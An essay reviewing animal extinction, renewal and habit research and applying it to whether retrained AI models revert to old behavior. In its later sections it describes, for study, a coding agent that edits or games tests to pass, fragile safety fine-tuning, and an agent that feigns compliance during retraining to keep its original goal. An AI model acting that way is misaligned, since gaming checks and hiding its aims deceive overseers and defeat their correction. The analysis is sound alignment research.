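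Defenders of the effect suggest that it requires conditions the failed studies did not meet. Some of those studies used pictures that people fear readily. *Are fear memories erasable?* describes two by Kindt and Soeter in which extinction after a reminder did not prevent the return of fear of spider pictures. Memory strength may also matter. *Destabilizing Different Strengths of Fear Memories Requires Different Degrees of Prediction Error* proposes that a strong memory becomes unstable only if the reminder is surprising enough. These suggestions are plausible, but they cannot easily explain the registered replication, which used the same colored squares and schedule as the original. Chalkia and colleagues argue that searching for special conditions makes sense only once the basic result has been replicated.

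Even a reliable effect would not show that the old memory had changed. The reminder is an extinction trial, so the procedure is extinction with a long pause after the first trial. A reviewer of *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales* raises this objection to retrieval-extinction experiments in general. The pause might improve the new learning without changing the old. Schiller and colleagues' second group had a much longer pause and showed no benefit, which counts against this explanation, but most replications have not included such a group.

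### Extinction in several contexts, spaced trials and gradual change

Experimenters have had more success with procedures that are not meant to erase the original learning. *Extinction produces context inhibition and multiple-context extinction reduces response recovery* (2013) reports two experiments in which people learned to predict an outcome in one context, underwent extinction, and were tested in a new context. Extinction in several contexts reduced the recovery of the old predictions.

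On Bouton's account, the participants had learned "no outcome" in more places, so they were more likely to retrieve it in another one. But under the two-cue rule, moving to a new context also removes the inhibition that, according to Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), protects the original learning from erasure. In the earlier example, extinction in one context left the cue at 0.49. Full extinction in a second context would lower it to 0.24, and in a third to 0.12. The result in people could therefore reflect wider extinction learning, weaker original learning or both. The same ambiguity arises when a retrained model behaves well in a new setting after training in many others.

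It is also unclear whether spacing out extinction sessions weakens the original learning or broadens the new learning. An and colleagues observe that adding more tones to a single session eventually stops helping, and that stronger extinction then requires rest between sessions. Their measurements suggest that repeated sessions weaken connections in the amygdala. But sessions on different days also teach the animal that the cue is safe at different times, which would broaden the new learning if time serves as a context. Lebron et al. gave their rats two trials a day for five more days, and the rats with prefrontal damage were slower to benefit. This fits the second explanation better, because the damaged area mainly helps animals retrieve what they learned in extinction.

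Gradual extinction is the most likely of these procedures to change the original memory. In the experiment described earlier, rats whose shocks faded out showed less reinstatement than rats whose shocks stopped abruptly. *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain* explains this as the latent-cause theories do: small reductions in the shock keep each surprise small, so the animal should revise the old memory instead of starting a new one.

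This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the proposal that strong memories need a larger surprise before they become changeable. Perhaps the surprise must be moderate, large enough to unsettle the memory but too small to start a new one. But without an independent definition of "moderate", that idea could fit almost any result.

### Reminder cues and repeated rounds of extinction

Reminder cues, like the one Brooks and Bouton used with rats, are the clearest case of a procedure that extends the new learning to more situations. The cue helps only when it is present at the test, so the original learning is presumably still there when the cue is absent.

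In *Reminder Cues Modulate the Renewal Effect in Human Predictive Learning*, Bustamante, Uengoer and Lachnit (2016) had 46 students predict whether foods eaten in fictitious restaurants would upset a patient's stomach. A picture of one drink preceded most training trials with a particular food, and a picture of another drink preceded most of its extinction trials. In a third restaurant, students who saw the training picture predicted stomach trouble again, but those who saw the extinction picture showed no renewal. The type of picture had a large effect, accounting for about a third of the relevant variation in renewal (partial eta squared = 0.336).

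The extinction picture might have worked only because nobody had fallen ill after it. In a second experiment, each picture preceded stomach trouble on half of its trials, and the difference between the groups remained. This suggests that the pictures helped people recall a phase of the experiment, and did not only predict illness or health directly. However, neither experiment tested a group without a picture, so the training picture may have caused part of the difference by strengthening renewal.

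Gámez, Rojas-Iturria and Bernal-Gamboa (2025) made a comparison of that kind in *The impact of an extinction reminder on AAB renewal*. They analyzed data from 68 students in a similar task, with a neon sign as the reminder. The sign reduced renewal in students who had seen it on every extinction trial, but not in those who had seen it on 75 percent of extinction trials or had never seen it before.

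Gámez and colleagues conclude that a reminder may need a strong association with extinction. But the pictures in the earlier experiments worked as reminders even though they had appeared on only 80 percent of the extinction trials for the critical food. A sharp threshold between 75 and 80 percent is unlikely. The two tasks differed in other ways, and chance may also have played a part, since each of the 2025 groups had only 16 to 19 students.

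A weak association may help explain disappointing results outside the laboratory. In one study of people afraid of public speaking, the reminders were a distinctive pen, a bright green clipboard and a white coat. Two of these had also appeared in other phases, so they were not associated only with extinction. Other studies with fearful people have also found modest benefits or none.

Animals can also learn from extinction itself. In *Emergence of complex dynamics of choice due to repeated exposures*, Donoso, Packheiser and colleagues (2021) put eight pigeons through 6 to 26 sessions of training, extinction and renewal. In each session, the birds learned under white light to peck left for one new picture and right for another. The light then changed color during the trials, and choices for one picture no longer had any consequence. Finally, the white light returned, but choices for that picture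 still went unrewarded.

Renewal weakened over the sessions, and in later ones some birds abandoned the learned choice almost as soon as the colored light appeared. The pictures were new each time, so repeated extinction of one association cannot explain the decline. The birds had probably learned something about the sequence, including that the return of the white light did not bring back the reward. That knowledge carried over to new pictures, while what the birds had learned about each picture could have stayed intact.

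## Habits and goal-directed actions after extinction

When a rat resumes pressing an extinguished lever, it may be trying to get the old food, or the chamber may be triggering a movement that no longer depends on food. Renewal experiments usually count presses, which isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, so some experimenters have combined extinction with outcome devaluation.

### What a rat still knows about the old outcome

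An extinguished response is hard to test in this way because a rate near zero cannot fall much further. Robert Rescorla routinely rewarded such responses with a different food for a while before testing. This brought their rate back up and, according to earlier results, had little effect on the rat's knowledge of the original food.

*Inhibitory associations between S and R in extinction* (Rescorla, 1993) summarizes these experiments as showing that, even after extensive extinction, an aversion to the food that a response had originally earned still reduced that response. The reduction was selective, so a general loss of appetite cannot explain it. The test took place without food, so the rats must have remembered what the response used to produce.

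The 1993 experiment reached the same conclusion by another method. Sixteen rats learned four responses, each under its own signal. One rat, for example, might earn pellets for pressing a lever during a noise or poking its nose into a hole under a steady light, and sugar water for pulling a chain during a tone or pulling a handle under a flashing light. Over six days, Rescorla extinguished the lever press by presenting the noise without pellets. The rats had made about nine responses a minute during the sounds before extinction, but by the end they made about one every two minutes during the extinguished sound.

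Rescorla retrained the lever and chain with a third food, then turned on the lights while the rats had access to the lever and chain. The steady light raised lever pressing more than the flashing light did. The rats had never pressed the lever under either light, and only the steady light shared the lever's earlier outcome, pellets, so they still knew that pressing had led to pellets. The effect was about as large for the extinguished lever as for the chain, which had not been extinguished.

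The noise also remained associated with pellets, since it raised nose poking, which had earned pellets, more than handle pulling. But it no longer raised lever pressing more than the tone did. Rescorla concludes that extinction had taught the rats not to press the lever during the noise and left their knowledge of the pellets largely intact.

Later experiments by Travis Todd and colleagues found that a place can also inhibit a particular response. *Contextual Control Of Instrumental Actions And Habits Following Retroactive Interference* (Steinfeld, 2019) describes the design. Rats learned and then extinguished two responses in chamber A. Under different signals, they also learned and extinguished one of these responses in chamber B and the other in chamber C. In the test, each response returned less in the chamber where the rats had extinguished it under another signal. This supports the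 idea that a place inhibits the response directly, at least for rewarded responses.

Both of Rescorla's methods could overestimate what survives extinction. A signal for pellets may be such a strong reminder that it revives even a weak memory. Devaluation takes several days, during which a damaged memory might recover. *Response-outcome associations remain functional through interference treatments* (Rescorla, 1996) tested the second possibility with a procedure that replaced the old reward, as retargeting usually does.

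For eight days, rats earned one food by pressing a lever and a different food by pulling a chain. For the next eight days, both responses earned the same new food. Rescorla then gave the rats an aversion to one of the original foods over ten days. In the test, they made the other response more often than the one that had once earned that food.

To measure recovery, Rescorla had also trained the rats to choose between two further responses, and had reversed the correct choice when he introduced the new food. If the first phase of training had fully recovered during the ten days, the rats should have gone back to their first choice. They still mostly made the newer choice, although its share of responses fell from 89 to 77 percent. So there was some recovery, but probably too little to explain why the old food still mattered.

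### Renewal of actions and habits

Rescorla's experiments show that knowledge of an outcome can survive extinction, but not whether that knowledge controls a response that returns in another place. Steinfeld and Bouton (2020) studied this question in *Context and renewal of habits and goal-directed actions after extinction* by combining renewal with devaluation. Steinfeld's thesis reports ABA experiments with the following steps.

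1. In chamber A, 32 rats had three sessions of lever pressing, enough to produce a goal-directed action, and 16 others had twelve, enough to produce a habit. A session ended after 30 pellets, so the rats earned 90 or 360 pellets in total.
2. With the lever removed, half of the rats in each experiment acquired an aversion to the pellets through lithium chloride, and the other half served as controls. This took place in both chambers, until the first half ate almost no pellets.
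3. In chamber B, the rats had three or four 15-minute sessions in which pressing earned nothing.
4. Each rat then spent ten minutes in A and ten minutes in B with the lever but no food.

Both experiments produced renewal in A. After the short training, rats with the aversion pressed significantly less there than the control rats, by 1.09 standard deviations, so their pressing had returned as a goal-directed action. After the long training, the aversion made no detectable difference, so pressing had returned as a habit. These rats still refused nearly all the pellets Steinfeld offered them afterwards, which rules out a failure of the devaluation. However, with only eight rats in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

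The habit was also less stable than the final test suggests. When the rats with long training first entered B for extinction, the aversion clearly reduced their pressing, but by the second session this effect had disappeared. The move to a new chamber may have weakened the habit, which then partly recovered overnight, but Steinfeld acknowledges that the pattern is hard to explain.

In further experiments, Steinfeld and Bouton tested rats in a third, neutral chamber, C. According to Bouton, pressing returned there as an action that depended on the food, whether the rats had had short or long training in A. Returning rats to A revived the habit instead.

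Fujimaki, Hu and Kosaki (2024) found a similar result with resurgence in *Resurgence of goal‐directed actions and habits*. They trained rats to press a lever for 4 or 16 sessions, then extinguished the pressing while a second lever earned a different food. When the second lever stopped delivering food, the rats returned to the first. The resurgent pressing was goal-directed even after 16 training sessions, although an earlier test had shown it to be a habit. Fujimaki and colleagues suggest that habits depend on their context, or that learning about the second lever restored attention to outcomes.

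### Goal direction under a habit

A habit can turn back into a goal-directed action without extinction. In experiments published in 2021, Steinfeld and Bouton gave rats three sessions of lever pressing in chamber A and then twelve in chamber B, with pellets throughout. They then devalued the pellets in every chamber used and tested pressing without food. One experiment tested all the rats in A and B. A larger one, with 48 rats, tested half in A and B and half in C and B.

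| Training | Test | Did the aversion reduce pressing? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 sessions in A, extinction in B | A | Yes |
| 12 sessions in A, extinction in B | A | No |
| 3 or 12 sessions in A, extinction in B | C | Yes |
| 3 sessions in A, then 12 in B, no extinction | A or C | Yes |
| 3 sessions in A, then 12 in B, no extinction | B | Not significantly |

The larger experiment found the same effect in A and C, about 1.06 standard deviations. Leaving the place where the habit had formed was therefore enough to produce the effect, even when the rats did not return to the place where they had first pressed for food.

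The evidence that pressing in B was a pure habit is weaker. In the smaller experiment, the aversion reduced pressing in B by 0.63 standard deviations, compared with 1.23 in A. In the larger experiment, the test statistic Steinfeld reports for B implies a reduction of about 0.5. Neither reduction was significant, but the difference between B and the other chambers was not significant in either experiment. The rats in B may have pressed partly from habit and partly for the food.

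Earlier work by Eric Thrailkill and Bouton also suggests a mixture of habit and goal-directed action. Even after short training, rats with an aversion to the food pressed less but did not stop. Moving them to another chamber reduced the remaining pressing, but did not change how much the aversion lowered pressing. Goal-directed action seems to carry over to new places, while habit depends more on the original one.

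Bouton concludes that a habit inhibits the earlier goal-directed learning but does not erase it. On this view, a habit resembles extinction in that the rat learns it second, which would explain why it depends more on context.

Surprising food can also make a habit goal-directed again. Bouton and colleagues trained rats to press a lever for pellets until pressing became a habit, then gave them an aversion to the pellets. Half an hour of access to an unfamiliar kind of pellet in the home cage, just before the test, made their pressing depend on the food's current value again. In another experiment, a single session in which the lever produced a different food had the same effect. Bouton suggests that the surprise either acts as a change of context or makes the rat pay attention to what it is doing.

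### Disagreements about how habits form

The strongest opposing view is a 2020 model by Omar Perez and Anthony Dickinson in which habit learning erases knowledge of the outcome. As it stands, the model cannot easily explain why that knowledge reappears in another chamber or after a surprise.

The model builds on Dickinson's proposal that habits form when an animal stops experiencing a relation between how fast it responds and how much reward it gets. Early in training, a rat that presses a lever faster gets more pellets. Later, it presses at a steady rate and no longer sees how changing that rate would affect its reward. This explains why habits form more readily when rewards depend on elapsed time than when they depend on the number of presses.

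Bouton instead emphasizes how predictable the reward is. In experiments by Thrailkill and colleagues, rats could earn pellets by pressing a lever only during 30-second tones, and about half of the tones brought none. Their pressing was still goal-directed after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, about three times as many as usually produce a habit without such a signal. When every tone brought at least one pellet, a habit formed, even though the number of rewarded presses was the same. Bouton proposes that rats stop attending to a behavior once its reward is certain.

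This account has exceptions. When the signal was the lever sliding into the chamber, habits formed whether or not the reward was certain. Bouton also needs a second theory of attention to explain the effect of reward schedules, because the theory that explains the effect of predictability makes the wrong prediction about schedules.

Brain lesion studies support the idea that both kinds of control coexist. Khamassi and Humphries review experiments showing that damage to the upper outer part of the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex, prevents habits from forming, while damage to the upper inner part makes animals behave habitually from the start. Christina Gremel and Rui Costa trained mice whose lever pressing was goal-directed in one chamber and habitual in another. Damage to the outer part made it goal-directed in both chambers.

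The shift to habit may also be less gradual than the associative theories imply. *Revealing abrupt transitions from goal-directed to habitual behavior* (2023) reports that animals switched suddenly after thousands of trials, and that damage to the outer striatum blocked the switch. The researchers propose that a higher-level process chooses between the two kinds of control. That would fit Bouton's findings, since such a process could also switch back to goal-directed control.

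Evidence from people is less consistent. One study produced a habit through extended training, but Sanne de Wit and colleagues later failed to do so in five experiments. Bouton suggests that their training may have created habits, which some feature of the procedure then turned back into goal-directed actions. That is possible, but without evidence of which feature was responsible, the same explanation could be given for almost any failure to produce a habit.

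### A returning response and a returning goal

When the rats with long training returned to chamber A, they pressed for pellets they would not eat. A habit, or cached response, can therefore return without the goal it once served.

An animal can also return to an old goal through a different response. Rescorla found that an extinguished noise no longer had any special effect on lever pressing but still made rats nose poke for pellets. This is only a partial example, because the rats had learned to nose poke beforehand. The evidence would be stronger if an animal found an entirely new way to get the food.

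"Goal" has a limited meaning in these experiments. A hungry rat still wants food after a lever stops producing it. So even if the value of the food still controls pressing after extinction, that does not show that the desire for an outcome would survive training designed to remove it.

Several observations can help to separate a returning response from a returning goal.

| Change in the test | If only the response has returned | If the old goal has returned |
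|---|---|---|
| The old outcome has lost its value | Behavior continues at about the same rate | Behavior falls before the response produces the outcome again |
| The old response is blocked, but another route is open | The old movement is attempted, or behavior stops | Behavior shifts to the other route |
| The old outcome has moved | Behavior leads to its former place | Behavior leads to its new place, once that is known |

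Persistence alone is weak evidence of a habit. Some experimenters weaken the link between a response and its reward and count continued responding as habitual. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* points out that a person who wants the reward should keep responding as before if responding has no drawback and still raises the chance of reward, even by 30 percentage points instead of 60.

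A single devaluation test can also mislead. The same rats can press from habit in one chamber and for food in another, so a result from one chamber may not hold in the other. In chamber B after extinction, even the rats with short training showed no significant effect of the aversion, but this was not evidence of habit because they were hardly pressing.

A response can also depend on more than one outcome. In experiments Rescorla published in 1995, a response earned first one food and later another, and an aversion to either food reduced the response by a similar amount. Devaluing only the newer food would have shown that the action was goal-directed, but not that it also depended on the older food.

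## The argument from extinction to failed retargeting

The animal experiments give some reason to expect that retrained agents will go back to old behavior, but only if the agents resemble animals in the relevant ways. The argument has four premises:

1. What produces the old behavior is separable from its expression, so the behavior can stop while its basis survives.
2. Retraining stops acting on that basis once the agent's outputs are right on the retraining data.
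3. Later inputs differ from the retraining data in ways the agent can detect.
4. The correction generalizes across that difference less well than the original behavior does.

If all four hold, the old behavior should return on some later inputs. Strictly, this also depends on how much less well the correction generalizes. Suppose that on the retraining data the agent has a tendency of strength O toward the old behavior, and that the correction exceeds it by a margin M. On a later input, a share a of the old tendency carries over, and a share b of the correction. The old behavior then returns if

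aO > b(O + M), or equivalently a/b > 1 + M/O

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, the ratio a/b is 1.5, so the old behavior returns only if the margin is less than half the strength of the old tendency. With a larger margin, the new behavior persists even though the correction generalizes less well. This calculation assumes that the correction simply subtracts from the tendency, which is a simplification.

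An ordinary test at the end of retraining reveals little about the margin. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) derive a formula for how the rate of wanted responses changes when training slightly shifts a language model's internal scores for the next word. The change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model will complete the response as wanted. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the same internal shift changes the rate about 25 times less. Two models that both behave well on nearly every test prompt may therefore have very different margins.

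### Objections to the premises

Separability requires only that a change of input, or a little training, can bring the old behavior back more easily than it could create that behavior in an agent that never had it. A neural network can meet this requirement even though it keeps no separate record of each behavior. One could object that the same parameters contribute to many outputs, so training that changes an output also changes what produced it, but this does not rule out the old behavior being easier to restore than to create.

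Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found that a model pretrained on English and French soon stopped writing French when they fine-tuned it on English alone, but lost its internal representation of French only later. This supports separability, but it also suggests a harder objection. A model that can still represent French has kept an ability, but not necessarily a tendency to write French unasked, and the argument needs some of that tendency to survive too. In the animal experiments, the behavior returned without new training, which is direct evidence that the tendency survived. The argument would need the same kind of evidence from models, showing that a lost behavior can return without new training.

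The claim that retraining stops acting on the old basis is not literally true. The parameters keep moving after the outputs are right, because the error rarely reaches exactly zero and each batch of examples differs a little from the last. Luo and colleagues explain why this movement is slow. With Adam, a common training algorithm, each step moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate, η, however small the error. Over t steps, the parameter moves a distance ηt if the steps all point the same way, but typically only η√t if their directions are random. With a learning rate of 0.0001, moving a parameter by 0.01 takes about 100 consistent steps or 10,000 random ones. In their measurements, behavior changes at the pace of consistent steps and representations change at the pace of random ones, which fits this account.

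Long retraining can therefore erase an old behavior that short retraining would only suppress. But the random drift that erases it also erodes whatever else the retraining data leave unused, including abilities that the developers want to keep. Developers can protect those abilities by holding the parameters close to their earlier values, but Luo and colleagues found that this could also preserve the representations behind the suppressed behavior.

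The premise is easier to defend in reinforcement learning because the reward acts only on responses the model produces. If the old behavior appears in one response in 10,000, retraining directly corrects it about once per 10,000 responses. Retraining never directly corrects the behavior if it would appear only on inputs that retraining does not include.

Later inputs almost always differ from the retraining data in some way, if only in the date or the user's wording. The premise that they differ detectably is therefore almost too easy to satisfy, since a critic could find some difference to blame whenever the old behavior returns. A useful prediction has to name the difference beforehand. The pigeon experiment by Peschken and colleagues gives some help in choosing it, because it suggests that features gain control over behavior by coinciding with the events that matter. A feature that was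 absent from the original training but present throughout retraining coincides perfectly with the new reward, so the correction may become tied to it, and is less likely to become tied to a feature that varied freely during retraining.

Developers can also address this premise directly by drawing the retraining data from the situations in which people will use the agent. This should help, but some of those situations do not exist yet, and others, such as a real opportunity to move a company's money without oversight, are too dangerous to stage.

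The fourth premise is the weakest. *Minding the Gap*, a paper on the treatment of addiction, states without qualification that conditioned responses generalize readily while extinction depends on context. But Khoo and colleagues conclude from their work with rats that leaving the extinction context does not reliably trigger renewal. Clinical results are also mixed. *Renewal of challenging behavior in an intensive outpatient clinic* covers 98 participants whose treatment continued through changes of person, setting or task. Challenging behavior returned after fewer than half of these changes, about 25 percent by one criterion and 40 percent by another.

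Neural networks also give a reason to expect the opposite asymmetry, because new training often overwrites what a network learned earlier. The best reply is that the breadth of the training data may matter more than the order of training. Developers usually correct a language model with far less varied data than produced the behavior, and a correction learned from narrow data may not generalize far. Huang and colleagues found that safety training on narrower data was faster to reverse. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) similarly proposes that safety behavior is fragile because training on formulaic refusals produces a narrow set of responses with little connection to the requests.

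If breadth is what matters, the premise will fail in some cases. If a model picked up a quirk from a few hundred similar examples and developers then trained it out across every kind of task, the quirk should be less likely to return than the premise implies. Anyone relying on the premise therefore has to defend it case by case, by comparing the data that produced the old behavior with the data used to correct it.

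### Counterparts and predictions

Most of the animal effects have a counterpart in a trained model. Testing for these counterparts usually requires a comparison model that has the same general abilities but never learned the old behavior.

| Animal effect | Counterpart in a trained model | Predicted observation | Result that would refute the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal after a change of context | The input features around the task change, without further training | The old behavior is most frequent when features of the original training return, and more frequent in unfamiliar settings than in the retraining setting | The old behavior is equally rare in all these settings |
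| Spontaneous recovery | None with fixed parameters; the nearest is later training on other data | The old behavior increases although the data contain no examples of it | No increase, or an equal increase in the comparison model |
| Reinstatement | The model meets old data or old rewards again, apart from the task | The old behavior returns when the model next does the task | No return, or an equal change in the comparison model |
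| Rapid reacquisition | Developers train the old behavior again | The retrained model learns it in fewer steps than the comparison model | Both models need the same number of steps |
| Resurgence | The new behavior stops earning its reward | The old behavior increases more than other alternatives do | The new behavior continues, or the agent tries all alternatives equally |

These predictions test different premises. Relearning speed is evidence of whether anything survived the correction, but it is weak evidence of how well the correction generalizes, because a model could relearn an old fault quickly and still never show it in ordinary use. If the old behavior is equally rare in every setting, the correction has generalized well across those settings, but the basis for the old behavior may still be there.

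Time has no direct counterpart, because a stored model does not change. If a later date in the input brought the old behavior back, that would count as renewal. Later training on other data is a closer match to the passage of time, because it could disturb the correction more than the learning underneath.

A language model can also learn a pattern within a single input, without any change to its parameters. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) tested for spontaneous recovery of this kind of learning in linear transformers, a simplified version of the networks behind most language models. It proves that recovery cannot occur under certain conditions, and finds none in trained models. An apparent recovery of 8 percent of the lost response in one kind of model was an artifact that disappeared with proper controls, such as a comparison with a cue that was new to the model. Tests of later training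 need similar controls, since almost any fine-tuning can change a model's behavior slightly.

A test of reinstatement has to present the old data or rewards apart from the task. If developers train the model again on examples of the old behavior, they are measuring relearning. In animals, shocks usually revive a rat's fear of a tone only in the place where the rat received them. This suggests that re-exposure should affect a model most when the later test and the re-exposure share surrounding features, such as the same standing instructions.

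Relearning speed is informative only if the models start from the same point. Huang and colleagues compared models whose scores were closely matched before relearning, and those with more of the original training still relearned faster. *Lost but not erased* (2026), which used speech models to simulate people who lose their first language after adoption, controlled for general experience. Models that had switched from German to French relearned German faster than models that had switched from English to French learned it, so practice at switching languages cannot explain the advantage.

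Resurgence is harder to reproduce, because a deployed model with fixed parameters receives no reward. Developers could resume training and withdraw the new reward, or make the new method fail repeatedly within one task, for example by having a tool return errors. The second test is easier to run but less like the animal procedure. A thorough test of an agent would combine failure of the new method with the features of its original training, because these two triggers had the strongest effect together in the human experiments that Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues cite.

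### Differences between extinction and retargeting

Extinction withholds a reward, while retargeting usually trains a replacement response. In supervised fine-tuning, raising the probability of the new response lowers the probability of the others, so training pushes against the old response directly. This makes simple extinction a poor model of retargeting. The argument still holds, however, because old behavior also returned after experimenters had rewarded another response or paired an old cue with an opposite outcome. Those experiments are a better guide to retargeting than extinction alone, and they make it more important to test what happens when the new reward is lost.

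Developers can also mix old data into retraining. This should help if they pair the old situations with the new reward or response, because the correction then also covers situations with the features of the original training. It may hurt if they keep the old reward, because that continues to train the old behavior.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, describe a related dilemma in agents that learn from a store of past experience. After the reward changes, an agent with a large store keeps learning the old values from old records. A small store soon loses those records, but it also loses accurate information about places the agent has not visited lately. Their method deletes old records only from the neighborhood of new ones, which removes outdated rewards and keeps the rest. Even well-chosen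 data do not guarantee that a correction will last. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* reports that adding safety examples to later fine-tuning does not reliably preserve safe behavior.

Being able to copy a model makes the argument easier to test. Returning a rat to chamber A changes the rat, so the order of later tests matters. Developers can give identical copies of a model thousands of different tests, and can train a comparison model from an earlier saved version. They can also inspect the model's internal activity, though a representation they find there may reflect only an ability. If the old behavior does return, they can retrain the model with the contexts in which it appeared. All this makes the argument matter less in practice, but developers still have to think of the right context or find it by searching.

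The argument does not apply to a model retrained from scratch if the new training never teaches the old behavior. Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, however, and it does not help if the behavior came from general text that the developers would also use to train the replacement.

Anselme and Güntürkün's evolutionary explanation of relapse does not apply to networks, but shared error correction can produce renewal without it.

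The difference between learning and inference also limits the comparison. *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness* (2025) applies the Rescorla-Wagner model to how language models weigh the parts of an input, and compares models to animals because both give extra weight to surprising signals. But it describes the two processes as fundamentally different, because an animal learns over many trials while the model makes a single inference with fixed parameters. This parallel suggests how context might select a response, but it is not evidence that old learning survives retraining.

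### Whether a returning behavior shows a returning objective

The argument's conclusion is only about behavior, which can return without the goal that first drove it. Rats, for example, can resume pressing a lever for food they will not eat. Suppose developers reward a coding agent for programs that pass a set of tests, and it learns to edit the tests. They train it to leave the tests alone, but later it edits them again. To find out why, they lock the test files. If the agent keeps trying to edit them, it has probably recovered only the editing routine. If it instead writes a program that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected answers, it is pursuing a passing score by another route.

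Even the second result would not show that an old objective had disappeared and returned. The agent's objective may have been a passing score throughout, with retraining blocking only one way of getting it. To tell these cases apart, developers would have to test for other ways of getting a passing score both right after retraining and later.

### Agents that plan from an explicit goal

An agent might escape the argument if all its behavior came from a single stored goal. Developers could overwrite the goal, and nothing would remain to suppress. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment, proposes something close to this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, under the name "Just Retarget the Search". The proposal has three steps:

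1. Find the AI's internal concept of the desired target, such as what the user intends.
2. Find the internal search process, the part that looks for ways to reach whatever target it receives.
3. Set that process directly to pursue the concept.

This is a direct edit, whereas retargeting in this argument works through further training. Wentworth assumes that the AI has usable internal concepts of the things people care about, and that it has a general search process that can be given different targets. He acknowledges that either assumption could fail. If both hold, the proposal would remove the "inner alignment problem", the risk that training gives an AI a different aim from the intended one. It would not settle which target to choose, and Wentworth does not consider it robust enough to try on a superintelligence. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* adds that the AI's concepts of what people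 care about might exist but be very fuzzy.

In the comments, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah doubts that the AI systems that matter will work by retargetable search. Search is slower than heuristics, the shortcuts that determine which plans it considers, and Shah expects training to favor shortcuts specific to one goal. Changing the goal would then leave the old shortcuts in place. Another commenter gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program whose search relies on knowledge of how to win. Much of that knowledge would be useless if its goal were changed to maximizing its number of pawns.

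Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for instance, straight-line distance is a useful guide to any destination. Wentworth would also change only the outermost search, so the AI could still set itself subgoals. Shah accepts that a learned system could plausibly have this structure and sees no very strong reason for the method to fail on it. But Shah expects real systems to be more specialized.

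Shah and Wentworth also disagree about whether someone with full access to an adult human's brain could easily retarget it. Shah expects they couldn't. Wentworth basically expects they could, since people take on new tasks all the time, but thinks the result would be quite unlike a normal human. Wentworth says "most people mostly just operate out of cache", which resembles the psychologists' account of habit. If AI systems also store many of their responses, old routines could remain after the goal is replaced and return even without the old goal.

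Tests of planning agents give some support to this worry. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) introduced a test inspired by experiments that detect planning in animals and people. In the basic task, an agent learns that one destination is worth 4 and another 2. The value of the first then drops to 1, but the agent trains only in a small zone around that destination. A good planner should now head for the second destination from anywhere outside the zone. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) found that two well-known planning agents adapted poorly to such a change. Earlier work had found the same for a third agent.

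Some planners fail this test because they update their stored values only for the places they are visiting, so old values persist elsewhere. Others fail because they predict several steps ahead on the assumption that they will behave as they did before. Wan and colleagues found that a planner with neither fault adapted in a simple grid world. The two well-known agents failed mainly because they did not keep an accurate model of their environment after the change. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues substantially improved these agents' adaptation by deleting outdated records locally. The argument applies to a planner to the extent that its stored values and shortcuts fail to change when its goal does.

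An explicit goal can also depend on context. For example, the warehouse robot could plan to fetch blue crates in the hall and red crates elsewhere.

Planning also creates a problem that extinction does not. Hudson (2026) points out in *Corrigibility Transformation* that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to preserve that goal, because the agent is less likely to achieve it once it stops trying. A capable agent might therefore behave as its developers want during retraining and return to its old aim afterwards. From outside, this could look exactly like renewal, but the remedies would differ. More varied retraining data may help a correction generalize, but it may only teach a strategic agent to hide its aim in more situations.

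Hudson proposes a goal that removes this incentive. The agent can freely refuse any change to its goal, so it gains nothing by giving up reward to prevent one. Its reward for each action is the value the action would have under the original goal if the agent refused changes, whether or not it actually refuses. A small bonus for accepting then makes acceptance the better choice. Hudson proves that, under stated conditions, this does not reduce performance. But the developers would still have to train the agent to adopt the new goal in every relevant context, and the argument from extinction gives reason to doubt that this training would work.

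## Recovery of old behavior in small networks and reinforcement learning agents

An artificial agent can go through the same ABA procedure as a rat. In *Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs*, Walther, Diekmann and colleagues (2021) used it to test a simulated robot navigating virtual mazes. The robot received only its camera images, with no separate signal to identify the context. The lights were red in context A and white in context B.

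### Renewal in maze-running agents

The robot learned by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates how much reward will follow from each move in each position. The estimate for making move A in position S is written Q(S, A). After every move, the training procedure calculates an error:

R + γ max Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)

Here R is the reward just received, S′ is the new position, and max Q(S′, a) is the estimate for the best move available there. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the network's weights, which set the strength of its connections, to reduce the error. The robot usually made the move with the highest estimate, but 30 percent of the time it moved at random, so it kept trying alternatives.

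The agents also learned through experience replay. At each step, an agent stored a record of its position, its move, the reward and its next position, and its network trained on a random batch of the stored records. Once the store was full, each new record replaced the oldest. Some agents could store 5,000 records and others only 150. Walther and colleagues used the small store to imitate damage to the hippocampus, which replays recent experience in animals.

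In a T-shaped maze, the agents had 300 trials in context A, where the left arm gave 11 points and the right arm 1. They then had 300 trials in context B and 300 more in A, with both arms giving 1 point. The renewal score compares how often an agent chose the left arm at the end of extinction in B and at the start of the return to A. A score of zero means no change. Agents with the large store scored 0.59, and agents with the small store scored −0.14. In the rat experiment that the simulation copied, normal rats scored 1.08, and rats given a drug affecting the hippocampus scored 0.45.

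The agents with the large store resembled animals in other ways too. They kept preferring the left arm for about 50 trials after moving to context B, so their first learning carried over. They also showed ABC renewal under lights that mixed red and blue. This renewal was weaker than ABA renewal, and weaker still when the mixture contained less red.

In a harder maze, agents lost 20 points if they entered a certain zone, so they learned to walk around it on the way to a goal. During extinction in B the zone was harmless, and they learned to cut through it. When the red lights came back, agents with the small store still cut through, but agents with the large store took the detour again until they learned over further trials that the zone was now safe in A as well.

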